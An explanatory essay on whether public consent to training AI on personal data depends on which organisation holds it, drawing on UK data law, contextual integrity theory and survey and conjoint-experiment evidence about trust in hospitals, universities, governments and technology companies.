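# Why public consent to AI training depends on who holds the data

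## What do consent and social licence mean when data trains AI?

Companies, hospitals and universities train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on large collections of data, much of it about people, such as their scans, test results, messages and purchases. Public agreement to this seems to depend partly on which organisation has the data. Many people who would let a hospital or university use their records would refuse to let a technology company use them. Researchers have repeatedly tested how much of that difference comes from the organisation itself and how much from the purpose, the safeguards or whether people were asked, but their results disagree. "Permission" also covers several different things, so the discussion needs clearly defined terms.

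### One record and its keepers

A hospital laboratory measures a patient's cholesterol and adds the result to her record. Her doctor reads it and changes a prescription. This is direct care, the use of a patient's record to treat that patient. Some months later, the hospital removes names and addresses from several hundred thousand results, including hers, and passes them to a software contractor, which trains a model to predict heart attacks. This is secondary use, the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it. The contractor's data is de-identified, but somebody who knew enough about the patient might still recognise her from it.

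The hospital here is the data holder, the organisation that keeps the data and decides, or appears to the public to decide, who may use it. The contractor is a recipient, an organisation to which the holder passes data or gives access. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the UK's main data protection statute, classifies the same organisations differently. A controller determines the "purposes and means" of using personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the hospital ordered the model for its own wards and the contractor follows its instructions, the hospital is the controller and the contractor is a processor. If the contractor decides to use the records for a product of its own, it has started to set the purposes and becomes a controller too, even if the records and computers stay the same.

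Legal terms can differ from everyday ones in ways that matter for trust. In law a processor counts as a recipient but not as a "third party", so a hospital could correctly state that it had given records to no third party while engineers at a company acting as its processor worked on all of them. "Holder" is not a legal term of this kind. The holder is usually the controller, but a statute may oblige a family doctor's practice to hand over the records it keeps, and patients may still think the doctor decides what happens to them.

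### Three kinds of permission

The hospital might justify passing on the patient's result by saying that she consented. UK law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of her wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act, so her silence would not count. Consent in practice may not meet that standard. Online, organisations mostly rely on "notice and consent", in which they show users a notice and then ask them to agree. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which users felt neither informed nor in control of the choice.

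The hospital might instead answer that it had a legal basis that doesn't require consent. MRC's *GDPR* (2021), the UK Medical Research Council's guidance for researchers, covers two such bases, "public task" and "legitimate interests", and treats them as separate from a participant's consent to join a study. The consent form a volunteer signs may therefore not be the legal ground for using her data. Using health data requires a further condition as well as a legal basis. *When is consent appropriate?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a pregnancy yoga class. The instructor's basis for using a client's due date is the contract for the class, and the further condition is likely to be explicit consent. Medical confidentiality is a separate common-law duty. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets researchers in England apply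 to use patient information without asking the patients.

A basis of this sort may come with an opt-out, which lets an organisation use a person's data unless they object. Opt-outs look a little like consent, and organisations sometimes describe them that way. But the people who stay in include those who approve, those who never got round to objecting and those who have never heard of the scheme, and the number who stay in does not show how many belong to each group.

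Both answers may fail to satisfy the patient or the newspapers. The hospital would then lack a social licence, which is society's acceptance of an activity. Complying with the law is not enough to secure it.

### Where the idea of a social licence comes from

One of the two origins of the phrase "social licence" is the work of Everett Hughes, an American sociologist who wrote in the 1950s about what sets an occupation apart. *The Social Drama of Daily Work* (Schneewind, 2024) explains that, in Hughes's terms, an occupation has "license" when society lets its members do things that other people may not, and it claims a "mandate" when it also tells everyone else what proper conduct in its field is. This licence can be legal, such as American physicians' monopoly on surgery and prescriptions, or purely social, such as the trust communities have long placed in healers to handle substances that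 can kill as well as cure.

Social licence also has roots in industry. Joyce and Thomson, both consultants, wrote *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (2000) for mining companies that held valid government permits in Latin America but still met local opposition strong enough to threaten their projects. They argued that a mine needs a licence that no government, court or company audit can supply, and that this licence "can only come from the acceptance granted by your neighbors." Most accounts credit the term to Jim Cooney, a figure in the mining industry, in 1997. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, disproves this with earlier uses, including a speech by a Shell director in June 1996 and a doctoral thesis probably drafted by November 1995. A British business inquiry of 1993–95 used "licence to operate" in the same sense. All of these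 writers assumed readers already knew the phrase, and Vanclay concludes that its inventor may never be identified.

Accounts differ on whether social licence is one idea or two. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* (Muller, Kalkman and colleagues, 2021) traces a single history from Hughes through corporate responsibility and mining to health data. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes two mostly distinct literatures. Vanclay's history fits this second account better, since it runs back through oil, chemicals and banking without touching Hughes. The difference affects who can hold a licence. In Hughes's sense, a licence belongs to the members of an occupation, so a software contractor does not acquire doctors' licence by receiving their files. In the mining sense, a licence attaches to an operation, and the people it affects can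 give it to anyone who earns it, including a technology company. The holder's identity is therefore nearly decisive in Hughes's sense, but only a starting point in the mining sense.

Carter and colleagues brought the term "social licence" into the argument over patient records to explain the failure of care.data, an English scheme to collect family doctors' records centrally. The term is still used in that argument, but it remains imprecise. Muller and colleagues searched three databases in February 2021 and found 220 publications that used it, of which nine described a social licence for health research. Only three of the nine definitions specified who grants the licence. Muller and colleagues define it as an intangible societal approval that lets researchers collect, use and share health data because people trust the work to match the values of the data's subjects, other stakeholders and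 the public. People who live near a mine can block its road, but a dataset of several hundred thousand blood tests has no obvious neighbours, so it is hard to say whose refusal would revoke the licence. Vanclay cautions that an absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted a licence, and that the licence is a metaphor nobody should try to measure. If that is right, a poll with a comfortable majority is evidence about a social licence but cannot prove that one exists.

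### Contextual integrity

Legal permission and social acceptance differ often enough to need an explanation, and the most influential one is the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. A flow of information is proper if it fits those norms and a violation if it breaks them. Privacy therefore does not require secrecy, and a patient's cholesterol result can reach her doctor, a nurse and a laboratory technician without violating it.

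Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters. In the blood test case, the data type is a cholesterol result, the subject is the patient, the sender is the hospital and the recipient is the contractor. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, by sale, under legal compulsion or with the subject's agreement. Consent is therefore one possible transmission principle among several, though much of privacy law treats it as central. The hospital, which holds the data, is the recipient when the patient gives her blood and the sender when it passes the result to the contractor.

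Changing even one parameter creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies this rule to AI companies that report users' conversations to the authorities. Whether a flow fits the norms depends on all five parameters together, according to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025), which discusses official statistics. The theory therefore predicts that identity matters. If an advertising company replaces the contractor, the flow is new and people may well object. But the theory doesn't rank the five parameters, so it doesn't predict that identity matters most. Nissenbaum's own example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. People were outraged both by the missing consent and by the company as an unacceptable recipient, so the scandal cannot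 show how much of the anger each caused.

Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include purpose. Anupam Datta, a collaborator who helped to formalise the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for use, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. She reasons that a firm can buy a company to get data it could never have received by transfer. Without a parameter for use, it is harder to tell whether consent depends on who holds the data or on how they will use it. Someone who trusts a hospital more than a technology company may be judging the organisations themselves or guessing what each would do with the data.

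The theory also has a moral part. Existing norms are presumed right, but a new flow of information can override them if it better serves the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their results will leak may lie to their doctors, which harms both them and medicine. The purposes of medicine can also justify reporting an infectious disease against a patient's wishes. Public disapproval of a flow is therefore a reason to examine it, but does not by itself show that the flow is wrong.

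### What training does to consent

During training, a program makes a prediction from each example in the collection, compares it with the right answer and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine its output. The final parameters reflect everybody's records and contain no separate entry for the patient that the hospital could look up and erase. If she withdraws, the hospital can delete her result from its database, but any influence it had on the model remains, and the sure way to remove that influence is to train again without her data. Kyi and colleagues point out that it is hard even to establish which data went into a complex AI system, and that consent notices work when data is collected but fail when it is later reused.

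The uses are also open-ended. A heart attack predictor has one use, but a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, cannot list everything people will do with its product, and consent is supposed to be specific. UK law has loosened this requirement. Since 5 February 2026, a person can validly consent to an "area of scientific research" whose purposes nobody can yet fully identify, if the request meets recognised ethical standards and, where possible, lets them agree to only part of the research. This includes commercial and privately funded research that can reasonably be described as scientific. Whether building a commercial chatbot qualifies is debatable.

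Consent is also harder to interpret when AI infers things that people have not disclosed. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) discusses researchers who paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, compared the answers with the colours in the workers' social media photographs, and reported markers of depression. The paper sharply criticises this method and rejects the popular view that AI can infer everything from everything, but it accepts that inference undermines rules that protect only "sensitive" data. Someone who agrees to share photographs has not obviously agreed to a guess about her mental health, and a wrong guess may harm her as much as a right one.

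### Four ways of asking

Researchers mostly study these attitudes in four ways. A poll can show what share of a population gives each answer to a fixed question on a given day. A conjoint or discrete choice experiment asks people to judge or choose between packages whose features vary, and can show how much each feature matters when people must trade them off. A vignette experiment asks people to judge short scenarios whose details vary at random, and can show whether changing one detail changes their judgement. In a public deliberation, a varied group of citizens hears evidence and discusses it over hours or days before making recommendations. This can show what people accept, and on what conditions, once they know more. Kyi and colleagues would let such assemblies give or refuse consent on everyone's behalf, including for training generative AI.

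In two large vignette studies, Nissenbaum and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin found that when a description leaves out some of the five parameters, people fill the gaps differently. Polls are the most prone to this problem. For example, the question "Would you share your health data with a technology company?" leaves out most of the parameters.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each in which somebody received their conversations. The vignettes varied seven details, including the recipient (such as a hospital, a big technology company or an insurer) and the purpose, which ranged from training AI models to personalising advertisements. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect on how appropriate or worrying people found the sharing, but informed consent, anonymity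 and the removal of identifying details did have an effect. The result for recipients is awkward for contextual integrity, a theory that treats the recipient as one of its five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have disliked the sharing whoever received the data. But every vignette began with conversations that participants had already had with ChatGPT, so the experiment did not vary who held the data first.

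## How much does willingness to share depend on who is asking?

Most polls suggest that willingness to share data depends heavily on who receives it. When an interviewer reads out several organisations and asks which of them may have a person's health data, the share who agree can differ by 60 percentage points between the most and the least popular. Question wording also changes the answers, sometimes by nearly as much, so the figures can't be interpreted without the questions. Tran and colleagues, however, could not detect any effect of the recipient on how people judged the sharing of their ChatGPT conversations.

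### Polls on health and personal data

*Sharing health data for research purposes* (Dotter, Haug and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,308 adults in Germany in June 2022. Interviewers asked which organisations people would give access to their health data "if no inference can be made about you", and people could name several. They named German universities most often (91.2%), followed by government agencies involved in health research, such as the Robert Koch Institute (86.3%). Universities around the world got 50.5% and drug companies 30.3%. Only 3% would have given access to none of them.

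Willingness to share is 41 points lower for foreign universities than for German ones. Foreign universities do much the same work and are no more commercial, so the profit motive can't explain the gap. Dotter and colleagues think people favour organisations they know and trust. Doubts about whether German privacy rules would still apply abroad might also play a part.

Kühnel and Wilke (2025), in *Health data sharing in Germany*, report another telephone survey, of 1,004 adults in December 2023. It asked whether people would share their health data "anonymously for medical research purposes" with each of five kinds of institution, on a five-point scale from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not". Respondents were least willing to share with technology companies, for which the survey gave Google, Facebook and Apple as examples, and 66% were unwilling. Half were unwilling to share with small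 and medium-sized companies. About 29% would share with private research institutions and 43% with public ones. Respondents were most willing to share with health insurers, at about 57%.

In Dotter and colleagues' survey, 91% of respondents would share data with German universities, while in Kühnel and Wilke's, 43% would share with public research institutions. Both were telephone surveys in Germany that promised anonymity, and they took place eighteen months apart. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, and the answer formats may explain part of the gap. Dotter and colleagues' respondents chose names from a list, and someone mildly in favour of universities would probably choose them. Kühnel and Wilke's respondents could choose the middle of a scale, and 31% did so when asked about private research institutions. Kühnel and Wilke also suspect that positive wording and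 online sampling inflated an earlier German result, in which eight in ten people were willing to share.

British polls show the same effect. Understanding Patient Data, which tracks British opinion on health records, compares two of them in *A State of the Nation* (2026). In 2024, 83% of people trusted the National Health Service (NHS) to keep patient data secure. In May 2026, 52% were confident that it had strong protections in place. The 2024 poll offered only "agree" and "disagree", while the 2026 poll also offered "unsure", which 27% chose. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each poll. The level of support in a poll is therefore weak evidence by itself. How organisations rank within a single poll is better evidence, because the format is the same for all of them.

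Who is asking matters less for data that companies collect. Hirst, Stoffel and colleagues surveyed 1,534 people in the UK online in the summer of 2020 about the records that shops, search engines, social networks, phones and fitness trackers keep on their customers (*Understanding Public Attitudes and Willingness to Share Commercial Data for Health Research*, 2023). For health research, 61.1% would share such data with a government institution, 61.0% with an academic one and 43.1% with a private organisation. When asked about sharing each type of data with academic researchers, people were most willing to share loyalty-card records (51.8%) and least willing to share social media data (30.4%). Willingness therefore varied by 18 points between organisations and by 21 between types of data. Companies already hold all of this data, but many people who would share it with a university would not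 share it with another private organisation.

The widest gap comes from a YouGov poll of more than 3,000 people in the UK and the US in late 2018. Alford, in *Public trust in health data sharing has sharply declined, survey reveals*, describes the results for Imperial College London, whose researchers commissioned it. In the UK 75% would share their health records with their doctor, about half with academic or medical research institutions, and 5% for commercial purposes. In the US the figures were 60%, about a quarter, and 5.5%. (Alford also writes that almost two-thirds of Americans would refuse their own doctor, which is incompatible with the 60% who would agree.)

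This poll, like many others, changes both who gets the data and what happens to it from one end of the range to the other. A doctor is a recipient whose purpose everybody knows, while "commercial purposes" describes a use and leaves the respondent to imagine the company. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 70-point gap in the UK comes from the recipient and how much from the use. Dotter and colleagues' "government agencies involved in health research" also have a purpose built into their description, and a tax office might have done much worse. Kühnel and Wilke stated the same purpose for every institution, which helps, but a respondent may not believe that Google would stop at medical research. People are willing to share when they know who is using their data and why, according to HDR UK's *Exploring public attitudes to health data research across the UK* (2025), but polls rarely separate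 the two. Separating them takes experiments that vary the recipient and the purpose independently.

### Where the ranking holds and where it breaks

In *Patient and Public Willingness to Share Personal Health Data*, a systematic review, Baines, Stevens and colleagues (2024) covered 135 papers from 2011 to 2021, almost half of them American. People were mostly willing to share with healthcare providers, researchers and non-profit organisations, and less willing to share with government bodies, private insurers, drug companies and other businesses. They also noticed that willingness falls as the recipient gets further from the patient's own care. Another systematic review, *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* by Cascini, Pantovic and colleagues (2024), covered 116 studies with 228,501 participants and found that attitudes to secondary use varied greatly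 with the recipient.

The evidence in both reviews is uneven. Baines and colleagues did not assess the quality of the papers they reviewed, and Cascini and colleagues rated most of theirs as moderate. Willingness to allow secondary use ranged from 10% to 98%, and both extremes came from studies of biobanks, which store samples and health information for research. Some of the studies are very small. In a Swedish study of 85 people, 71% were comfortable sharing data from their phones with universities or research centres and 11% with a private company. This fits the usual order, but the sample is too small to conclude much about Sweden.

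Understanding Patient Data reviewed more than 100 British sources and called the hierarchy of trust "remarkably consistent", with the NHS, health professionals and universities near the top and technology companies, social media platforms and insurers near the bottom. Baines and colleagues, drawing on some 20 countries, agree with an earlier review that there is no "clear, or static hierarchy". These findings are closer than they sound, because doctors and universities rarely rank near the bottom anywhere and technology companies rarely rank near the top. The organisations in between vary in rank, above all governments and insurers.

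Government ranks close to universities in Dotter and colleagues' German survey and level with them in Hirst and colleagues' British one, but near the bottom in general questions about trust in the UK. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked 4,947 adults online in July and August 2024 whether they trusted various organisations "to act in your best interest". Other polls, which Understanding Patient Data has collected, asked specifically about trust with health data.

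| Organisation | Trust it to act in their best interest (DSIT) | High trust in it with health data (polls collected by Understanding Patient Data) |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 85% | 64% (national bodies) to 69% (GP practices) |
| University researchers | 76% | – |
| Drug companies | 68% (their researchers) | 43% |
| Private healthcare providers | – | 49% |
| IT suppliers to the NHS | – | 40% |
| Health technology companies | – | 39% |
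| Government | 38% | 34% (national) |
| Social media companies | 33% | – |

By these figures, the British trust drug companies with their health data more than they trust their government. Germans seem to feel the reverse, but they were asked a different question. The German interviewers asked about a public health agency that does research, while the British pollsters asked about "the government", which many people probably took to mean politicians. When Hirst and colleagues specified health research, 61% of British respondents were content with a government institution. Trust in the drug industry is also higher when the question names its researchers instead of the firms, although the two columns also measure different kinds of trust.

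Willingness to share data with insurers varies between surveys. In the American research, people often fear that an insurer will use their data to deny them cover. German statutory insurers came top in Kühnel and Wilke's survey, possibly because they cover most of the population and have to provide each member's electronic patient record, so they may seem more like part of the health service. But nationality can't be the whole explanation. Cascini and colleagues include a German survey from early 2017 of 668 people with a diagnosis of depression, of whom 4.5% would share data from a depression app with their insurer and 62.4% with scientists. These respondents seem to have given more weight to the sensitivity of the data, and what an insurer might do with it, than to any familiarity with insurers.

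A study by Jagsi and colleagues, which Baines and colleagues describe, found that people's comfort with sharing data with the same recipient can depend heavily on how it will be used. About 80% of participants were comfortable with insurance companies receiving their data to make sure that patients got the recommended care, but only 51% were comfortable if the insurers used it to decide on eligibility or reimbursement. Drug companies rank near the bottom of most lists, yet 93% were comfortable with them using the data to develop new treatments. A ranking that named only the organisations would have missed these differences, though the study was small, with roughly 215 participants.

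People do not fully trust even the top-ranked data holder on every question. In one British study in the same review, 71.3% of participants (1,969 people) could not fully trust the "big and bureaucratic" NHS to guarantee the security of electronic records, though they might still have preferred it to any alternative.

The ranking also depends on who answers. The Health Foundation's *How does the public feel about health technologies and data?* (2024), a British health charity's survey of 7,201 people aged 16 and over, found almost no gap among the young, with 55% of 16- to 24-year-olds trusting national NHS organisations with their health data and 52% trusting private healthcare providers. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 68% and 47%. In Hirst and colleagues' survey, 58% of people in their thirties would share commercial data with a private organisation, compared with 30% of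 those over 60. DSIT added a small telephone sample of people who barely use digital technology. Of these, 80% trusted the NHS, close to the online figure, but only 42% trusted academic researchers and 6% trusted social media companies. Most polls recruit online and miss such people, so they probably overstate public trust in universities and understate the gap between the NHS and other organisations.

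The differences shrink when the NHS remains involved. In May 2026, Understanding Patient Data asked 1,279 people in the UK whether they supported the NHS working with various outside organisations to make better use of patient data. Support was 47% for research organisations, 46% for universities, 44% for charities, 42% for drug companies and 35% for technology companies. The order is familiar, but the range is 12 points, compared with the 61 that Dotter and colleagues found. The answer options may again explain part of this gap. People asked about a partner of the NHS may also think of the NHS as still in charge, and so judge the holder as well as the recipient. Dotter and colleagues asked about people giving their data away directly, so their respondents had only a recipient to judge.

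### Has trust fallen?

Under a headline saying that public trust has "sharply declined", Alford reports that 5% of people would share their data with commercial industry in 2018, compared with about half in a 2016 Wellcome Trust study. The comparison is not valid because the two surveys asked different questions. According to Understanding Patient Data's summary, the Wellcome study asked whether people supported commercial organisations using health data for research, and 54% did. The Imperial team asked whether people would share their own records for commercial purposes. People could support research by a company without agreeing to share their records for "commercial purposes", so the change of question could account for the entire drop of about 50 points.

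DSIT's figures are more reliable because it asked the same question four times between 2021 and 2024. Trust in the NHS slipped from 89% to 85%. Trust in academic researchers held steady, while trust in social media companies fell after the first wave and then levelled off. Trust in government rose from 31% to 38% between August 2023 and the summer of 2024, a period that included a general election. None of these changes altered the ranking much.

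The 2022 report *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that how much people trust an organisation with data follows how much they trust it overall, so an organisation can lose that trust for reasons unrelated to how it handles data. Confidence in utility companies' data practices dropped that year, amid public argument about the energy crisis and the mismanagement of sewage.

More recent British figures are lower. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that confidence in the security of health data fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026. Between early 2026 and May, support for the NHS working with research organisations fell from 53% to 47%, and support for it working with drug companies fell from 48% to 42%. Both fell by six points, so people seem to have become warier of these partnerships in general without changing their preference for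 research organisations over drug companies.

The tracker's figures suggest that a disliked company can make people want to withdraw their own data while hardly changing their general opinion of data use. A third of respondents remembered stories about Palantir, the American data company that works for the NHS. Of these, 35% said the stories made them more supportive of using patient data, and 33% said they did not. But 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out of sharing, or to stay opted out, while 29% said they did not. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, however, and those who say they are more likely to opt out may not do so.

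### Does the ranking hold for AI training?

Most people polled about AI training are unfamiliar with it as a use of data. Seven in ten adults told DSIT that they knew little or nothing about how AI systems are trained.

The most favourable figure comes from the Health Foundation's survey of June and July 2024, in which 75% of people were happy for at least some of their health data to be used in building AI for the NHS. This is the figure usually quoted, and it combines the 29% who were happy for any of their data to be used with the 46% who were happy for some of it to be used. The remaining 25% refused altogether. Refusal was much more common in the lowest of six occupational classes (39%) than in the highest (16%). Willingness also varied with the type of data, as 59% would allow the use of information about their eyes and 44% information about their sexual health.

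The question didn't say who would build the systems. Respondents could have pictured NHS engineers or a large technology company under contract, and many probably pictured only the NHS. Counting "some of my data" as a yes also raises the total. In a 2026 Understanding Patient Data survey, 35% supported the NHS using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research and 43% for planning services. AI development had the least support of the three even when the data holder was the NHS, the most trusted in the country.

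Attitudes change when a private company is involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 83% of people in the UK are concerned about public bodies passing their data to private companies for AI training. The figure comes from the second wave of *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute. It deserves some weight because the survey used a panel recruited at random, whereas most online panels consist of volunteers. NatCen, the social research organisation that recruited the panel, describes the November 2024 fieldwork in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*

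The 83% and the Health Foundation's 75% are compatible. If both polls describe the same public, at least 58% of people must be willing to give some of their data for NHS AI while also worrying about public bodies passing it to companies for training. People who are concerned about a transfer can still accept it with the right safeguards.

Most frontier models learn from text on the open web, and polls about this usually mention copyright more than privacy. In May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, and pointed out that much of it is under copyright. Of those asked, 44% said no, 20% said yes, and the rest had no firm view. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. The question did not mention permission, but when YouGov asked separately how often AI companies have it, 28% thought rarely or never and 22%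 thought always or usually.

Mentioning consent seems to harden opinion. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among 212 members of the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour. Among 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The practitioners' opposition is more surprising, because much of their field relies on the practice.

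The sample is weak, though. Loakman and Lin collected their answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses. Of the "public" respondents, 30% worked in technology and 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a random sample of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the US over the next ten years. The questions and countries differ, but a gap this large suggests that people who dislike AI were more willing to fill in Loakman and Lin's questionnaire. The 90% is probably too high for the general public. The difference between the public and practitioners may be more reliable, since both groups came through similar channels.

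Neither of these polls was about a particular data holder, but another poll was about Meta. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to train its AI on its European users' personal data without asking for their consent, on the legal basis of "legitimate interests". noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) presents a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that noyb, a privacy campaign group, commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women), and 27% had never heard of the plan. On each service, about four in ten users remembered the notice Meta had sent them.

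noyb had an interest in the result. The strength of a "legitimate interest" depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and noyb had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. The word "want" also sets a high bar. A user who had shrugged at the whole thing would not have said that they wanted it, and few people positively want any organisation to reuse their data. Had the Health Foundation asked who wanted the NHS to train AI on their records, its 75% would surely have been lower, though hardly as low as 7%.

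The 68-point gap between the 75% and the 7% can't be attributed to the holder's identity alone, because one poll asked British people about medical records and tools for their own health service, while the other asked Germans about social media posts and a commercial chatbot. None of these polls asked the same people the same question about training for two different holders. They support only the more modest conclusion that the NHS is near the top and a large technology company near the bottom for AI training, as they are for health research, and that AI lowers support somewhat even for holders near the top.

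### Trust in a company and consent to its training

Trust and consent are related. In Kühnel and Wilke's survey, willingness to share data with research institutions rose steadily with trust in parliament, science and technology companies, most steeply with trust in science. But commentators often treat polls about trust as measures of consent, which is agreement to something specific rather than a general attitude towards an organisation.

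Public trust in the NHS does not always extend to its use of AI. In DSIT's survey, 85% of respondents trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, 73% to use data effectively to improve services, and 66% to let them make decisions about how their data is used. In one poll that Understanding Patient Data collected, most people did not trust the NHS to use AI to analyse their patient data, though in another, 54% supported its use of AI in patient care.

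Less evidence exists on the companies that train the most capable models, and some of what looks relevant concerns AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans surveyed in June and July expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next decade, while 6% expected it to help. This was the bleakest outlook among the 13 areas of life the centre asked about in 2026. Medical research had the brightest, with 57% expecting a benefit and 16% harm. Heavy users of AI were as pessimistic about privacy as people who never used it (69% and 68%), so frequent use does not seem to reassure people about their data. The centre did not ask how far people trusted any AI company. Their pessimism about privacy might reflect distrust of the companies, but it could equally reflect fear of hackers or government surveillance.

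Even high trust in an institution would not show that people accept every use of their data. Someone might trust a company to keep their messages secure and provide a good service, and still object to its training a model on them. The Health Foundation's respondents trusted the NHS most, with about two-thirds trusting it with their health data, and 72% were happy for their GP surgery and hospital to share that data with each other. Yet 64% were unhappy for the NHS to see information about their shopping, and 68% were unhappy for it to see what social media companies had collected about them.

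## Is it the holder or the purpose that counts?

Most polls don't separate the effect of the organisation from the effect of the purpose. An experimenter can do so by building scenarios at random. A computer picks an organisation from one list and, independently, a purpose from another, so over thousands of scenarios a hospital and a technology company each appear with marketing about as often as with research. If people still rate the company's scenarios lower on average, the stated purpose can't explain the difference. Comparing all the marketing scenarios with all the research ones gives the effect of the purpose in the same way.

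Randomising balances only what the scenarios state. If people doubt that a company will keep to its stated purpose, their doubt appears in the results as an effect of the company. The method also produces averages, which can hide cases where people accept a company for one purpose and reject it for another, unless the experimenter looks for such combinations of company and purpose.

### Calculating what each feature weighs

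Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses*, ran a conjoint experiment of this kind in July 2020 with 3,543 American adults. The polling company Ipsos had recruited them by sampling postal addresses, so they represent the country better than a panel of volunteers would. Each scenario combined a user of the data (a university hospital, a drug company or a digital technology company), a use (research, improving the quality of care, or marketing), one of nine kinds of information and one of four diseases, which makes 324 possible scenarios. Each person rated 15 of them, picked at random, on a five-point scale from "definitely would not share" to "definitely would share".

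Grande and colleagues then fitted a linear model to the ratings, with a university hospital as the baseline user and research as the baseline use. Replacing the hospital with a drug company lowered the average rating by 0.19, and replacing it with a technology company lowered it by 0.23, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Replacing research with marketing lowered it by 0.16. Because the model adds these changes together, it predicts that people would rather give data to a university hospital for marketing than to a technology company for research.

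To compare whole features, Grande and colleagues took the range of each one, its highest coefficient minus its lowest, and divided it by the sum of all the ranges. The coefficients they published are enough to repeat the calculation:

| Feature | Highest coefficient | Lowest coefficient | Range | Range ÷ 1.31 | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information type | +0.22 (walking, from phone apps) | −0.56 (spending, from banks and cards) | 0.78 | 59.5% | 59.1% |
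| User | 0 (university hospital) | −0.23 (technology company) | 0.23 | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| Use | 0 (research) | −0.16 (marketing) | 0.16 | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| Disease | +0.05 (COVID-19) | −0.09 (depression) | 0.14 | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Sum | | | 1.31 | 100% | 100% |

Rounding probably explains the small differences in the last two columns. On this evidence, the recipient matters somewhat more than the purpose, and both matter far less than the kind of information.

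These weights, however, depend heavily on which options the scenarios included. Bank records set the bottom of the information range. Without them, the range would shrink from 0.78 to 0.50 and the user's weight would rise to 22%. If the scenarios had covered only health records, as an NHS scheme might, the information feature would drop out, leaving the user with 43% and the use with 30%, assuming the other coefficients stayed the same. Because the weights would change even though attitudes to technology companies did not, the coefficient of −0.23 is a better guide than the 17% to how much people mind the company.

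Some of the 59% weight that Grande and colleagues give to information may also belong to the data holder, because their nine kinds of information name their source. Health information comes from electronic records, communication from social media, and spending from banks and credit cards. A respondent who balked at sharing social media messages may have been thinking of the messages or of the company that keeps them. The 17% covers only the recipient of the data, not the holder.

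Differences between people were much larger than either effect. Grande and colleagues set aside 337 people, almost a tenth of the sample, who answered "definitely would not share" to all 15 scenarios. They used a statistical model to sort the rest into three groups of people who answered similarly. For the baseline scenario, in which a university hospital uses health records for cancer research, the groups' predicted ratings were 2.02, 3.29 and 4.28. The gap between the least and most willing groups is about ten times the penalty for a technology company. That penalty was largest in the middle group (−0.32) and almost disappeared in the most willing one (−0.07), so the recipient seems to matter most to people who have not made up their minds.

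### Varying the holder and the recipient separately

The American scenarios did not vary who originally held the data, except through the kind of information. *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data* (Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) reports a discrete choice experiment that did, run in the UK, Iceland, Sweden and Norway in late 2020. Participants accepted or rejected a series of hypothetical transfers of health information. The holder, which the paper calls the "collector", was the person's healthcare provider, a research project they had joined, or a technology company whose app or service they had used. The recipient was a technology company, a drug company, a research project or a national authority. The scenarios also varied the reason for the transfer, what the person would be told, and whether a committee would review it.

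In their model the coefficients add up to a score, and a formula turns the score into a probability of acceptance. Each feature's coefficients sum to zero, so a positive number means more acceptable than that feature's average. These are the extremes, with weights calculated in the same way as before:

| Feature | Most acceptable | Least acceptable | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people are told | Told, and can opt out (+0.51) | Nothing (−0.90) | 1.41 | 39% |
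| Review | Sharing and use (+0.27) | None (−0.52) | 0.79 | 22% |
| Reason | Evaluating quality (+0.21) | Marketing (−0.47) | 0.68 | 19% |
| Recipient | National authority (+0.17) | Technology company (−0.26) | 0.43 | 12% |
| Holder | Healthcare provider (+0.11) | Technology company (−0.19) | 0.30 | 8% |

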